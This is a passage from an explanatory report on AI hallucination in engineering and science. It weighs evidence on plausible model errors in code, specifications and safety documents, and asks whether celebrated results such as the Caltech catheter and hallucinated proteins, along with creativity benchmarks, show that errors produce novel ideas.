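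Pavel and colleagues then put 20 relevant signals from the real list in the prompt. The models stopped inventing signals, but all three used "Wiping.System.Mode" where the task needed "Wiping.Mode". Finally, the researchers added a skeleton of the program and reported errors to the models. GPT-4.1 produced a correct program after one repair and GPT-4o after two. Codex never produced one, and its last two attempts left the wipers running with the hood open.

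An invented signal usually stops a program, so somebody finds it the first time the program runs. With a real but wrong signal, the program can keep running without doing its job. The better prompt therefore replaced some errors that a computer catches with errors that a person has to notice. The study's scoring deducts 0.2 points for an error that stops the program and only 0.1 for a wrong signal, though in a car the wrong signal could easily be worse. The study tested a single task with models that are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

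The evidence on false material properties comes mainly from tests such as the materials benchmark, where researchers were looking for errors, and not from values that reached a real drawing. There is even less evidence on misquoted building codes and standards. A model might, for example, quote a load from a superseded edition of a code. The clause number and vocabulary would be right, and an engineer who remembers the old edition might even recognize the figure, so only a comparison with the current edition would reveal the error. This example is hypothetical, and a documented case would be much stronger evidence.

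### What a late correction costs

Engineers have long believed that an error costs more to fix the later they find it. In a NASA conference paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) quantified this increase. They set the cost of fixing a mistaken requirement at one unit if the team finds it while still writing requirements.

| Phase in which the team finds the error | Cost of fixing it |
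|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing and build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The increase makes sense for hardware such as the bracket, which is much easier to change as a drawing than as a finished product. If a hallucinated requirement is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake, it will tend to remain in the design until the stages in the table where errors are expensive to fix.

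The numbers assume a project like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, so they would be different for a bicycle bracket. According to *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, an article by the development tools vendor iSYSTEM, the paper looks at several real projects. However, one of the paper's three costing methods used a hypothetical project. The highest estimate for the operations phase is more than fifty times the lowest, so the estimates support the general trend better than any particular multiplier. The paper also measured the cost of repairs, not injuries, and it predates language models by many years.

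Software may not follow the same pattern. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a blog post that draws on repair times for 7,000 reported defects, dismisses claims that costs rise by orders of magnitude as folklore. It adds that finding mistakes early also costs money.

This second point also applies to hardware. Suppose a model drafts 100 requirements, one of which is wrong, and correcting it immediately takes an hour. If an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each requirement, checking them all and fixing the error takes 26 hours. By the NASA multipliers, this wastes time if the designers would soon have noticed the error anyway, since fixing it then would take 3 to 8 hours. It may or may not save time if the error would have surfaced in integration and test, where the fix would take 21 to 78 hours. It saves time if the error would have reached operations,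 where the lowest estimate for the fix is 29 hours. Early checking is therefore most useful for plausible errors, which designers are least likely to notice as they work.

### Harm, near misses and warnings

No structure, vehicle or plant is widely known to have physically failed because of a hallucination in its design. This is only weak evidence of safety, because language models have been in wide use for about four years, while buildings and many machines last for decades. An investigator who finds a wrong number in an old calculation may also have no record of where it came from.

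Disciplinary cases are slow as well. In a 2026 discipline notice, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, a Canadian regulator, announced the suspension of an engineer for work on a house in 2015 and 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. For 2026, the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists two orders against engineers, which concern a lapsed licence and a failure to meet professional competency requirements. Mistakes that engineers make with AI today might not appear in such records for years.

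Confidential reporting schemes can be quicker because engineers use them to report errors that have not yet hurt anyone. In April 2026, one such scheme, Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS, 2026), published a report from somebody who had found a steel section with wrong properties in structural analysis software. A selection of older CROSS reports from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) includes a calculation error that a building control officer kept seeing in 2016. A flaw in design software turned out to be the cause. In a 2017 case, drawings generated from a digital model left out several columns of an eight-storey building, and nobody noticed before construction.

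These cases involved conventional software. They show that a designer can miss a wrong value from a trusted program, and that an omission can reach a building site. The same could happen with a hallucination, but none of these reports describes one.

The closest thing to evidence of real harm is a survey by Tradesafe, a supplier of workplace safety products. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 20% of workers surveyed had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an AI error in a safety document, and 36% had come across AI-generated safety documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information or missing steps. Only 23% of the safety professionals said such documents get an independent review, and 18% of workers said their workplace has a formal policy on who is accountable for errors.

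The 20% figure is alarming but hard to interpret. "Adverse outcome" could mean anything from a delay to a death, and several people may have witnessed the same one. "Associated with" is also weaker than "caused by". The figure's reliability depends on how Tradesafe chose its respondents and how many there were. In a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, compared with two and a half in a sample of 1,000. Tradesafe also has a commercial interest in safety concerns. None of these percentages comes from a comparison of AI-generated documents with human-written ones, which can also be vague and outdated.

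The survey is stronger evidence of missing checks than of injuries. Safety professionals are well placed to know whether anyone reviews a document, although some of the other 77% may not have known. Herbert Post, a vice president at the company, told EHS Today that leaders may presume somebody checked a document while the people closest to the task know that nobody did. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams, not employees, when unreviewed AI documents cause injury. That finding doesn't show how often such injuries happen.

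Most of the remaining evidence consists of warnings from people who know the field. Tobin (2026) warns in *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* that unreviewed AI content can create serious compliance risks, and Pullon, Michigan Tech and the Hazards Forum describe other ways things could go wrong. The invented drone parts and the wiper code are stronger evidence that plausible errors occur, but researchers produced and caught those errors in experiments.

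### Whether human mistakes are any different

One reply is that engineers made serious mistakes long before they had chatbots. IMechE's *‘There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes’* takes its title from Judith Hackitt, who led the review of building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire in London. Among other failures, the engineer in the Canadian case had not carried out a geotechnical assessment, which would have shown whether the ground could support the foundations.

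A model might have helped there. GPT-4 was good at listing everything a drone needs, although it was bad at naming the exact products, and a similar checklist for a house could have included the missing assessment. Engineers who reject AI because it makes mistakes should compare a project that uses it with the same project without it, since humans may well err more often on some tasks.

But the two kinds of mistake differ in ways that affect checking. An engineer who doesn't know a part number will usually look it up or leave a blank, so a colleague can see what is missing. GPT-4 filled in all five numbers for the carbonation system, and nothing on the page distinguished the correct one from the others. Reviewers also know roughly where people go wrong, so they look harder at a beginner's first bridge or at work done in a hurry. They reasonably assume that a person who describes a fitting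 precisely has the catalogue open, but that assumption was wrong for GPT-4.

A model's mistakes can also spread further than an engineer's bad habits, because a popular model can give the same wrong value to thousands of firms. If two colleagues check each other's work with the same model, they may both get the wrong value and take the agreement as confirmation. Conventional software has a similar weakness, as the recurring calculation error of 2016 shows, but the vendor of a calculation program can find the faulty line, correct it and notify every customer. A hallucination may depend on the wording of one prompt, so the developer may be unable to reproduce it or warn everyone who received it.

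Safety depends on how many errors survive checking, and a source that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in the design. If an engineer gets one value in 50 wrong and a colleague catches 80% of the errors, one value in 250 enters the design wrong. If a model gets only one value in 100 wrong, but its errors look so plausible that the colleague catches just half of them, one value in 200 enters the design wrong. The design is then less reliable even though the model made fewer errors than the engineer. If the colleague caught 80% of the model's errors too, only one value in 500 would be wrong, and the team would be better off with the model.

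## Whether the celebrated successes were hallucinations

Supporters of hallucination can point to two things that exist and work, a urinary catheter that hinders bacteria and proteins that do not occur in nature. William Broad credited both to AI hallucination in the New York Times in December 2024. Smith (2024), in *Scientist says the one thing everyone hates about AI*, retold the protein story for Fortune. David Baker, a University of Washington biochemist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had told the Times that hallucinations were central to "making proteins from scratch" and had helped his laboratory design about 10 million new ones.

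If hallucination produced these results, they would be better evidence than any brainstorming study, because people built the designs and measured their performance. Whether hallucination produced them depends on how each system arrived at its design.

### How the Caltech team designed the catheter

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder. Bacteria can swim up it against the flow of urine and cause an infection. In *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop the bacteria using only the shape of the tube.

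Liquid in a smooth tube moves fastest along the centre and hardly at all at the wall. A bacterium that crosses the tube has one end in faster liquid than the other, so the flow turns it. The turning is strongest near the wall, where it leaves the bacterium pointing upstream. The bacterium then swims along the wall, where the current is too weak to carry it back. Coatings that repel bacteria do little to prevent this. When the team simulated a surface that kept bacteria 3 micrometres away, the best swimmers got almost as far as they did without it.

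The team instead put triangular obstacles, rather like shark fins, on the inner wall. A bacterium that climbs one leaves the wall at the tip, and the slope sends it in a new direction. The liquid also speeds up as it squeezes past the tip, which turns the bacterium more sharply and sends it back downstream.

Four numbers describe the obstacles: their height, the length of their base, the position of the tip and the distance between neighbours. The researchers limited the height to 30% of the channel's width, because taller obstacles would clog the channel. They also kept neighbours at least half a channel width apart, because closer ones weaken each other's effect. They still had to find the best four numbers, and a full simulation of a single shape took ten minutes.

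Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation. They used a neural operator, a network that learns to turn one function into another, to predict the distribution of bacteria along the channel from the outline of the wall. Simulating 1,000 random shapes took ten hours on 50 graphics processors, and training the operator on the results took 20 minutes. Its error on 100 test shapes was about 4%, and it took 0.005 seconds per shape.

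The goal was to minimize the average distance that bacteria had travelled upstream after 500 seconds:

$$\langle x_{\text{up}} \rangle \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of bacterium $i$ along the channel, with upstream positions negative, and $N$ is the number of bacteria. Because a neural operator is differentiable, software can calculate how a slight change in each of the four numbers would change the predicted distance. An optimizer used these slopes to improve the shape step by step, and restarted from a slightly different shape whenever it got stuck. This took about 1,500 steps and 15 seconds. Running the same number of full simulations one after another would have taken more than ten days.

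The optimizer chose obstacles 30 micrometres tall and 62 micrometres apart in a channel 100 micrometres wide. The height is the maximum that the researchers allowed, and the spacing is close to the smallest in the training data. The tip position, −19.6 micrometres, is outside the range for training shapes with that spacing, which by the paper's formula ran from −15.6 to 15.6 micrometres. A surrogate is least reliable outside its training data, and an optimizer can favour a shape because the surrogate is wrong about it. Zhou and colleagues checked for such an error by running the chosen shape through the original simulation, which agreed with the surrogate.

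Then they tested it on real bacteria. In small channels under a microscope, every bacterium they tracked swimming upstream eventually turned back. But bacteria gathered near a sharp corner, so the team rounded the corners. For the final test, they printed tubes with the obstacles as rings on the inner wall. They connected one end of each tube to a syringe pump and the other to a dish of *E. coli*. After an hour they cut the tubes into 2 cm pieces, cultured the liquid from each piece and counted the colonies.

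The printed tubes contained about 10 times fewer bacteria than smooth ones when the liquid was still, and more than 100 times fewer at a flow of 8.9 millilitres an hour. Adults typically produce 25 to 60 millilitres of urine an hour, but the team chose lower flows because contamination is worse there. The famous 100-fold reduction comes from a one-hour laboratory test at one flow rate. Patients wear catheters for much longer, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure infections. They also note that the design cannot completely stop bacteria from swimming upstream, especially when there is almost no flow.

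### What the AI contributed to the catheter

People came up with the triangles. According to Caltech, a postdoctoral researcher mentioned the swimming bacteria to the engineer Chiara Daraio, who suggested trying simple geometries. Caltech says the 100-fold result came before the AI step, and that the AI added a further 5% in simulations. The paper credits the AI with a larger improvement, about 20% over the shapes in the training data, also in simulation, and describes the printed tubes as based on the optimized design. The rings were 1 mm apart in a tube 1.6 mm wide, which matches the optimizer's spacing.

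Even 20% is small compared with a factor of 100. The paper compares the printed tubes only with smooth ones, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction came from the optimizer and how much any reasonable triangle would have achieved. Zhou and colleagues add that other optimization methods could have worked too.

It is hard to find a hallucination in this process. The surrogate made small errors, but none of them led to the idea. For the bicycle bracket, the equivalent would be a program that tries different widths and thicknesses for the arm, calculates the stress and weight of each, and keeps the lightest arm that is strong enough, which few engineers would call hallucinating.

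Anima Anandkumar, who led the AI side of the project, does not defend unchecked ideas either. *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (Anandkumar, 2026) argues that science has plenty of ideas but lacks the time and money to test them. Anandkumar compares discovery to searching for a needle in a haystack, and says "it does not help if AI gives you a vastly bigger haystack". This is nearly the opposite of the argument that the best idea will be better if there are more ideas and they are more varied. As a warning, Anandkumar cites AI-discovered materials, many of which did not function as predicted when researchers tested them.

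Anandkumar's remedy is to build physics into the models so that fewer bad designs reach the laboratory. The essay reports that the catheter needed only one set of physical experiments, and it expresses hope that such models will minimize or even eliminate physical prototypes. The sharp corner is a reason for caution, because the team changed the design only after watching real bacteria. The Anima AI + Science Lab's *Neural Operator optimizes design of medical catheter* distinguishes this method from language models, which learn from text and cannot internally simulate fluid flow, so the catheter's success gives little reason to trust a chatbot.

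### How a network "hallucinates" a protein

The protein work is more reasonably called hallucination, if only because the researchers used the word themselves. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Programs such as trRosetta and AlphaFold predict the shape from the sequence. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues ran trRosetta in reverse to find new sequences that it predicted would fold.

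They began with a random sequence of 100 amino acids. For every pair of amino acids, trRosetta predicts how likely each possible distance between them is. A random chain almost never folds into a definite shape, so these predictions are vague at first. The program then replaces one amino acid at random, runs the prediction again and measures whether it has become more definite. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities $p_k$ with background probabilities $q_k$ that ignore the particular sequence:

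$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose there are only four possible distances and the background gives each 25%. If the network also predicts 25% for each, $D$ is 0. If it predicts 85% for one distance and 5% for each of the others, $D$ is 0.80.

The program keeps every replacement that raises the overall divergence and keeps one that lowers it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the drop and $T$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Accepting some drops lets the program escape from sequences that no single replacement can improve. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were nearly always at least as definite as those for natural proteins. The researchers did not specify a shape. Anishchenko described the proteins as "just what a computer dreams up" in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021).

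The team designed 2,000 proteins this way and tried to produce 129 of them in bacteria. Of these, 27 (21%) formed particles of uniform size in solution, and measurements with polarized light were consistent with the predicted folds. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, one of them after altering its surface, and all three resembled the predictions. Another of the three formed pairs, although the network had modelled it as a single molecule. Nobody confirmed the predictions for the other 102 proteins, but these did not necessarily fold wrongly, since bacteria can fail to produce a protein even when its design is sound.

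These counts help in interpreting Baker's figure of 10 million proteins, because a design on a computer is not yet a working protein. The 2021 proteins also had no function beyond folding. Smith reports that Baker told the Times he hopes to make more proteins "that actually do things".

Anishchenko and colleagues took the word "hallucination" from work on images. Google's DeepDream alters a picture until a network detects faces or other patterns in it more strongly, and people called the results hallucinations because they show no actual face. GeekWire reported in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that the protein researchers embraced the term, so they were not commenting on chatbots' false answers. Fortune's headline also overstates hallucination's role in the Nobel Prize. Protein designers had already been creating new proteins for years with physics-based software such as Rosetta, from Baker's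 group.

### When the network was confidently wrong

The closest parallel to a chatbot's confident falsehood is a set of failed protein designs. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used the more accurate AlphaFold2 to hallucinate proteins whose copies join into symmetrical groups. They tried to produce 150 designs in bacteria, choosing ones whose structures AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the right number of copies and measurements that matched the predicted structure.

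The researchers suspected that the search had produced "adversarial sequences", which earn high confidence from the network but have unrealistic physical properties. The optimizer had been rewarded for confidence, and after hundreds of steps it had apparently found sequences that the network misjudged. The catheter team ran the same risk when its optimizer picked an unusual tip position, but it could check the result with the original simulation.

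Wicky and colleagues then kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. They used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for the same shapes, and tested 96 of the new sequences. This time 71 (74%) produced large amounts of soluble protein, and at least 21 had the right number of copies in a strict test. The seven crystal structures the team solved closely matched the designs.

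A defender of hallucination could fairly cite this example, since a design that failed in the laboratory contained a good idea. It is better evidence than Galitsky's reactor, where the useful features were already on the list. But the useful part was the shape, which the network had got right, while the sequences had to be replaced. A different structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, did not confidently predict the intended structure for most of the original sequences, but it did for almost all the new ones. Checking the original designs with it would have flagged most of the failures before anybody made a protein.

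### What BindCraft changed

Later systems build such checks into the design process. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) presents a system that designs binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. A binder can be useful as a drug, for instance if it blocks a toxin or an allergen.

*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes BindCraft's three steps. First, the software hallucinates a binder with AlphaFold2, using slopes to guide the changes, as the catheter optimizer did. A second network then rewrites most of the sequence but keeps the part that touches the target. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on complexes of several proteins predicts the structure again. BindCraft discards a design if the new prediction differs too much from the original or has low confidence.

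Pacesa and colleagues report that 10% to 100% of their designs worked, depending on the target. *Behind the Paper*, an account by the BindCraft team, reports that 7 of 9 designs in the first test attached to their target. With only nine designs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 94%. Older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*.

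Hallucination does not account for all of this improvement, because better screening alone can raise success rates. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* used structure predictors only to judge designs from an older, physics-based method, and success rates still rose nearly tenfold.

Most binder designs still fail. In a dataset from Overath and colleagues that Anthropic used to compare screening models, experiments had confirmed 391 of 3,532 designs for 13 targets, or 11%. The dataset includes designs made with tools other than BindCraft, so it does not contradict BindCraft's higher rates, but it is a better guide to what a laboratory should expect from binder design in general.

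### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

A protein sequence is neither true nor false, but the prediction that it will fold into a certain shape can be false, and a false prediction is a hallucination in the narrow sense. The prediction was largely right for the three proteins whose structures the team solved, so these celebrated proteins were not hallucinations in that sense. The prediction was mostly wrong for the 150 designs that failed, at least about their sequences, so those designs were hallucinations.

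Advocates reply that a chatbot describing a nonexistent material and a network designing a nonexistent protein are both proposing things absent from their training data. In Smith's article, Amy McGovern, who leads a federal AI institute, objects that the public thinks hallucination is "all bad" even though it is giving scientists new ideas. James Collins, who looks for new antibiotics at MIT, describes asking models for "completely new molecules". The advocates are right that a model confined to its training data could not propose such molecules.

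But novelty is a bad test for hallucination, as Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, explains. Rathkopf, a philosopher, discusses a definition by Aithal and colleagues that labels an output $x$ a hallucination if the model gives it a very low probability density $q(x)$:

$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x \mid q(x) \le \epsilon\}$$

The user chooses the threshold $\epsilon$, a small number. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the rules behind every example, a filter based on this idea removed 95% of hallucinations. But in science, a true discovery may also lie far from the known examples. If departing from the data were enough to make a result a hallucination, every discovery would count as one, and the filter would discard most of them.

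Rathkopf judges an output by whether it misrepresents the thing it is about, which depends partly on how people interpret it. A website of computer-generated cats misleads a visitor who thinks a particular cat exists, but it accurately shows what cats look like. Brownell's colour-changing wood was likewise false only if taken as a report of an existing material.

The advocates' point is therefore an argument against their choice of word. If "hallucination" refers to anything new a model produces, it covers inventions as well as made-up part numbers, and the success of the inventions does not show that made-up part numbers are valuable. Even protein scientists use the word in both senses. AlphaFold 3's developers, whom Rathkopf quotes, call hallucination the "biggest issue" with their generative approach, because the model may invent plausible structure where a protein has none.

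Rathkopf proposes the term "corrosive hallucination" for errors that change somebody's conclusions, are not deliberate simplifications, and occur under conditions that nobody knows how to predict. AlphaFold reduces the danger by attaching confidence scores to each part of a structure, and Rathkopf notes that high scores have matched later experiments remarkably well. But high scores are much weaker evidence of accuracy when a search has optimized for them. The 150 failed designs also had high scores, and a search had selected them on that basis.

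This still matters even though the laboratory decides in the end because, as Rathkopf argues, scientists already rely on the output when they decide what to test. He is answering a view he attributes to the philosopher Eamon Duede, that AI is a tool for discovery and experiments provide the justification. Binder design supports Rathkopf's point. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory must make about 300 designs if 1% of them work, but only 26 if 11% work. A team that makes only 26 proteins is trusting the model to be right fairly often, and it can do so because other laboratories have counted how many designs failed.

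## Whether the errors are what makes the ideas new

The hallucinated proteins were new whether or not the network had predicted their shapes correctly, so they don't show that errors lead to new ideas. A more direct test is to make a language model hallucinate less and see whether its ideas become less original, as they should if the originality comes from the errors.

### Making a model hallucinate less

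In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three established methods of reducing hallucination to open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, and expected the models' creativity to drop.

In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them and then writes a final version. For the bicycle bracket, the model could find that the arm is too heavy by answering a question about its volume and density.

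A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and software can read logits from an early layer as well as from the last one. Contrastive decoding subtracts the early logits from the final ones before the model picks each token. This favours tokens whose scores rise in the later layers. In the earlier example of steel's elastic modulus, the final logits for 200, 70 and 30 were 4, 2 and 1. If an early layer gives 1, 2 and 1, the subtraction leaves 3, 0 and 0, and the chance of a wrong value falls from 16% to 9%. A filter that drops very unlikely tokens lowers that chance to 5%.

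The third method, retrieval, searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Here the collection held programming tutorials, documentation and code.

Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity on two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and bans up to five programming techniques per problem. Its measure of divergent creativity, the ability to produce different ideas, is the average share of techniques in the model's programs that no human solution used:

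$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|T_i \setminus H_i|}{|T_i|}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of techniques in program $i$, and $H_i$ is the set people used on the same problem. A program with five techniques, one of them new, scores 0.2. Convergent creativity is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid the banned techniques.

In the other benchmark, CS4, models must write stories that satisfy up to 39 constraints. It measures divergent creativity by how rarely a story repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

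| Method | Change in divergent creativity, programs | Change in divergent creativity, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Up to 12.5% higher for the smallest model, 2–4% higher for two others, −3% to +2% for Mistral | About 2–8% higher |
| Contrastive decoding | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | About 2–8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so a 12.5% increase would move a score from 0.20 to 0.225. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any of the methods.

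If novelty came from error, all three methods should have reduced novelty, but only contrastive decoding did so at all consistently. However, Banerjee and colleagues do not report how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks. Retrieval may have reduced it very little, because the programming problems were written as short stories and the documents were technical tutorials, so the search probably found few relevant passages. Chain of verification also gives the model a second attempt, which could explain the gain even if the checking removed no errors. The researchers did not test the two effects separately.

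They looked into why contrastive decoding lowered the scores. Activity in the early layers, which the method subtracts, predicted creative programs better than activity in the later ones. When they instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall, meaning the programs became more unusual without failing more often. That is hard to explain if the unusual parts are mistakes.

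The study's measures are a weakness. The divergence score ignores whether a program works, so a technique that breaks the program can count as creative, and a story is neither true nor false. The models were also small or old, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study is decent evidence against the simple rule that less hallucination means less novelty, but it provides little evidence about engineering designs such as brackets or reactors.

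### Whether "intelligent" hallucinations are false

In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to count useful hallucinations directly. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields, including aerospace, materials science and energy. One task asks for a transport system based on quantum levitation, in which a superconductor floats above a magnet. Six models each answered every task ten times, giving 6,000 answers, each limited to 70 tokens.

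Two of the tested models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and flagged answers that were false, unscientific or irrelevant. Yang and colleagues call an answer an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for both originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. They call the flagged answers "defective hallucinations".

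They compared several prompts. In the strict one, they asked for feasible, logically rigorous, novel and valuable ideas. The relaxed one left out feasibility and rigour, and a third added retrieved background knowledge to the strict prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of intelligent hallucinations, then the percentage of defective ones.

| Model | Strict prompt | Relaxed prompt | Strict prompt with retrieval |
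|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 8.3 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 6.3 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 10.4 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 18.6 / 0.5 | 7.9 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 | 9.8 / 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 | 49.0 / 0.2 |

In the last row, 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers counted as intelligent hallucinations, but the rule for that label doesn't require an answer to be false. An idea that is original, valuable and easy to build with existing parts would score 4, 4 and 5 and count as a hallucination. Both prompts even included an instruction to avoid "unsupported speculation".

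The published examples show that a response can be labelled a hallucination without stating anything false. One "intelligent" hallucination describes roads with built-in levitation grids, above which cars hover without friction. The human reviewer objects that this is not fully realistic with current technology, but that makes the idea impractical, not a false statement about anything that exists. One of the "defective" hallucinations for the same task is a remark about working with local governments on regulations, which is irrelevant but may well be true.

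Yang and colleagues had people review 600 answers in the field of artificial intelligence, and the reviewers agreed with about 85% of the judges' "intelligent" labels. But the reviewers applied the same definition as the judges, so their agreement doesn't show that the ideas contained anything false. The benchmark measures how often a model produces ideas that the judges rate highly, so it cannot show that falsehood is useful.

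Read that way, most of the numbers count against the idea that novelty comes from error. The two models with the most defective answers had the fewest highly rated ones. The relaxed prompt produced more highly rated ideas and fewer defective answers in all six models. Similarly, in Chen and Wang's experiment, a more careful prompt reduced hallucinations without reducing the number of valuable ones.

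The retrieval column is the best evidence that errors make the ideas new, because defective answers and highly rated ideas both became rarer with retrieval in every model. But the retrieved text was a short textbook definition of the principle in the task, which may have steered the answers towards textbook uses. If so, highly rated ideas became rarer because of the text that was retrieved, not because errors were removed. The HIC-Bench results can't show which explanation is right.

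### How models compare with people on design concepts

*Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (Ma, McComb and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's concepts for 12 design problems, such as a milk frother and a measuring cup for the blind, with ones that crowd workers had written for an earlier study. Two design experts rated samples for three of the problems. They rated GPT-3's concepts more feasible and more useful on all three, and less novel. If errors were a rich source of novelty, an early, error-prone model like GPT-3 should have produced more novel concepts than the crowd workers did.

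The experts agreed with each other only weakly, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact scores. Part of the crowd's novelty score also came from answers that no design team would want. One worker, asked for a new way to measure the passage of time, described a system of ropes for keeping a dog in a yard. That answer got the highest score for novelty and zero for feasibility and usefulness. In this comparison, more of the badly wrong answers came from people than from the AI.

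GPT-3 had a different fault. After a few concepts, it often repeated one of them with a new adjective or feature. Ma and colleagues measured this by representing each concept as a point, with similar texts close together, and calculating the volume of the smallest convex shape enclosing all the points. The average volume was 0.294 for the crowd and 0.259 for GPT-3. Adding the word "novel" to the prompt reduced GPT-3's average to 0.186.

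In *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, Ma, Grandi and the same two colleagues made a larger comparison. They used GPT-4 to generate 4,000 concepts for five problems, with eight combinations of randomness settings and eight kinds of prompt. They compared these with 500 human concepts from 2019, before chatbots could have influenced them. The human sets were consistently more diverse. The prompt that produced the most diverse concepts asked GPT-4 to expand each of its concepts and explain the reasoning and assumptions behind it. That is closer to checking an idea than to loosening it, although the added detail alone may have made the texts less alike.

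GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models. The 2026 study of student products by Terwiesch and colleagues includes newer ones, and the gap in diversity is smaller. On the study's diversity scale, the students scored 0.773, the original GPT-4 from 2023 scored 0.585, and GPT-4 Turbo from 2024 scored 0.756. But o3-mini, from January 2025, had the lowest score of all, 0.495, because a large share of its ideas were desk organizers.

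A pool that drew equally on four models from different companies scored 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. This did not require making any of the models more random or less accurate. Models from different developers presumably have different tendencies, so combining them adds variety that a single model lacks.

Terwiesch and colleagues also had consumers rate how novel each idea was. The students' ideas averaged 41%, and the two sets from the original GPT-4 averaged 37% and 36%. But the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. The students had more ideas that were novel but unappealing, and GPT-4 had more that were familiar but appealing.

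The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and there seems to be no public comparison of today's leading models with people on engineering concepts. The closest recent test, *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), uses more general knowledge. Models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had to give many different connections between two things. A question might ask for connections between the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and somebody who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One connection is through Max Verstappen, who drove for the same team as Vettel.

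The score for a set of connections $u_1, u_2, \dots$ is

$$s = \sum_{i} \gamma^{\,i-1} f(u_i)\, \min_{j<i} d(u_i,u_j)$$

with the connections in the order that gives the highest total. The quality $f$ runs from 1 to 5 and is higher for more specific links, so having a stepfather in common counts for more than having the same nationality. The distance $d$ to the nearest earlier answer runs from 0 to 1, and the first answer gets a distance of 1. The factor $\gamma$ slightly discounts later answers.

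Any connection that contains a false link has a quality of zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a model gives two true connections of quality 4 that are 0.5 apart, plus a fascinating but invented one. The score is $4 + 0.9 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 5.8$, and the invented connection adds nothing to it.

Wadhwa and colleagues found that the strongest models scored higher than weaker ones, although no single model covered all the good answers. Since false connections score zero, the better scores must come from connections that the judge, another language model, accepted as true. So models can get better at finding unusual connections without fabricating more of them. Telling a model to be creative helped only a little, and longer reasoning did not always help. However, connecting two celebrities is very different from designing a working mechanism, and a design concept can't be labeled true until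 somebody has tested it.

### What randomness adds

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's output less predictable, so it should be a good test of whether less predictable output is also newer. In HIC-Bench, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced both highly rated ideas and defective answers in all five models with an adjustable temperature. GPT-4o's highly rated ideas fell from 9.6% to 7.1%, and its defective answers from 1.3% to 0.6%. Terwiesch and colleagues found that temperature had a modest effect on variety, with GPT-4o scoring 0.618 at a temperature of 0 and 0.679 at 1.

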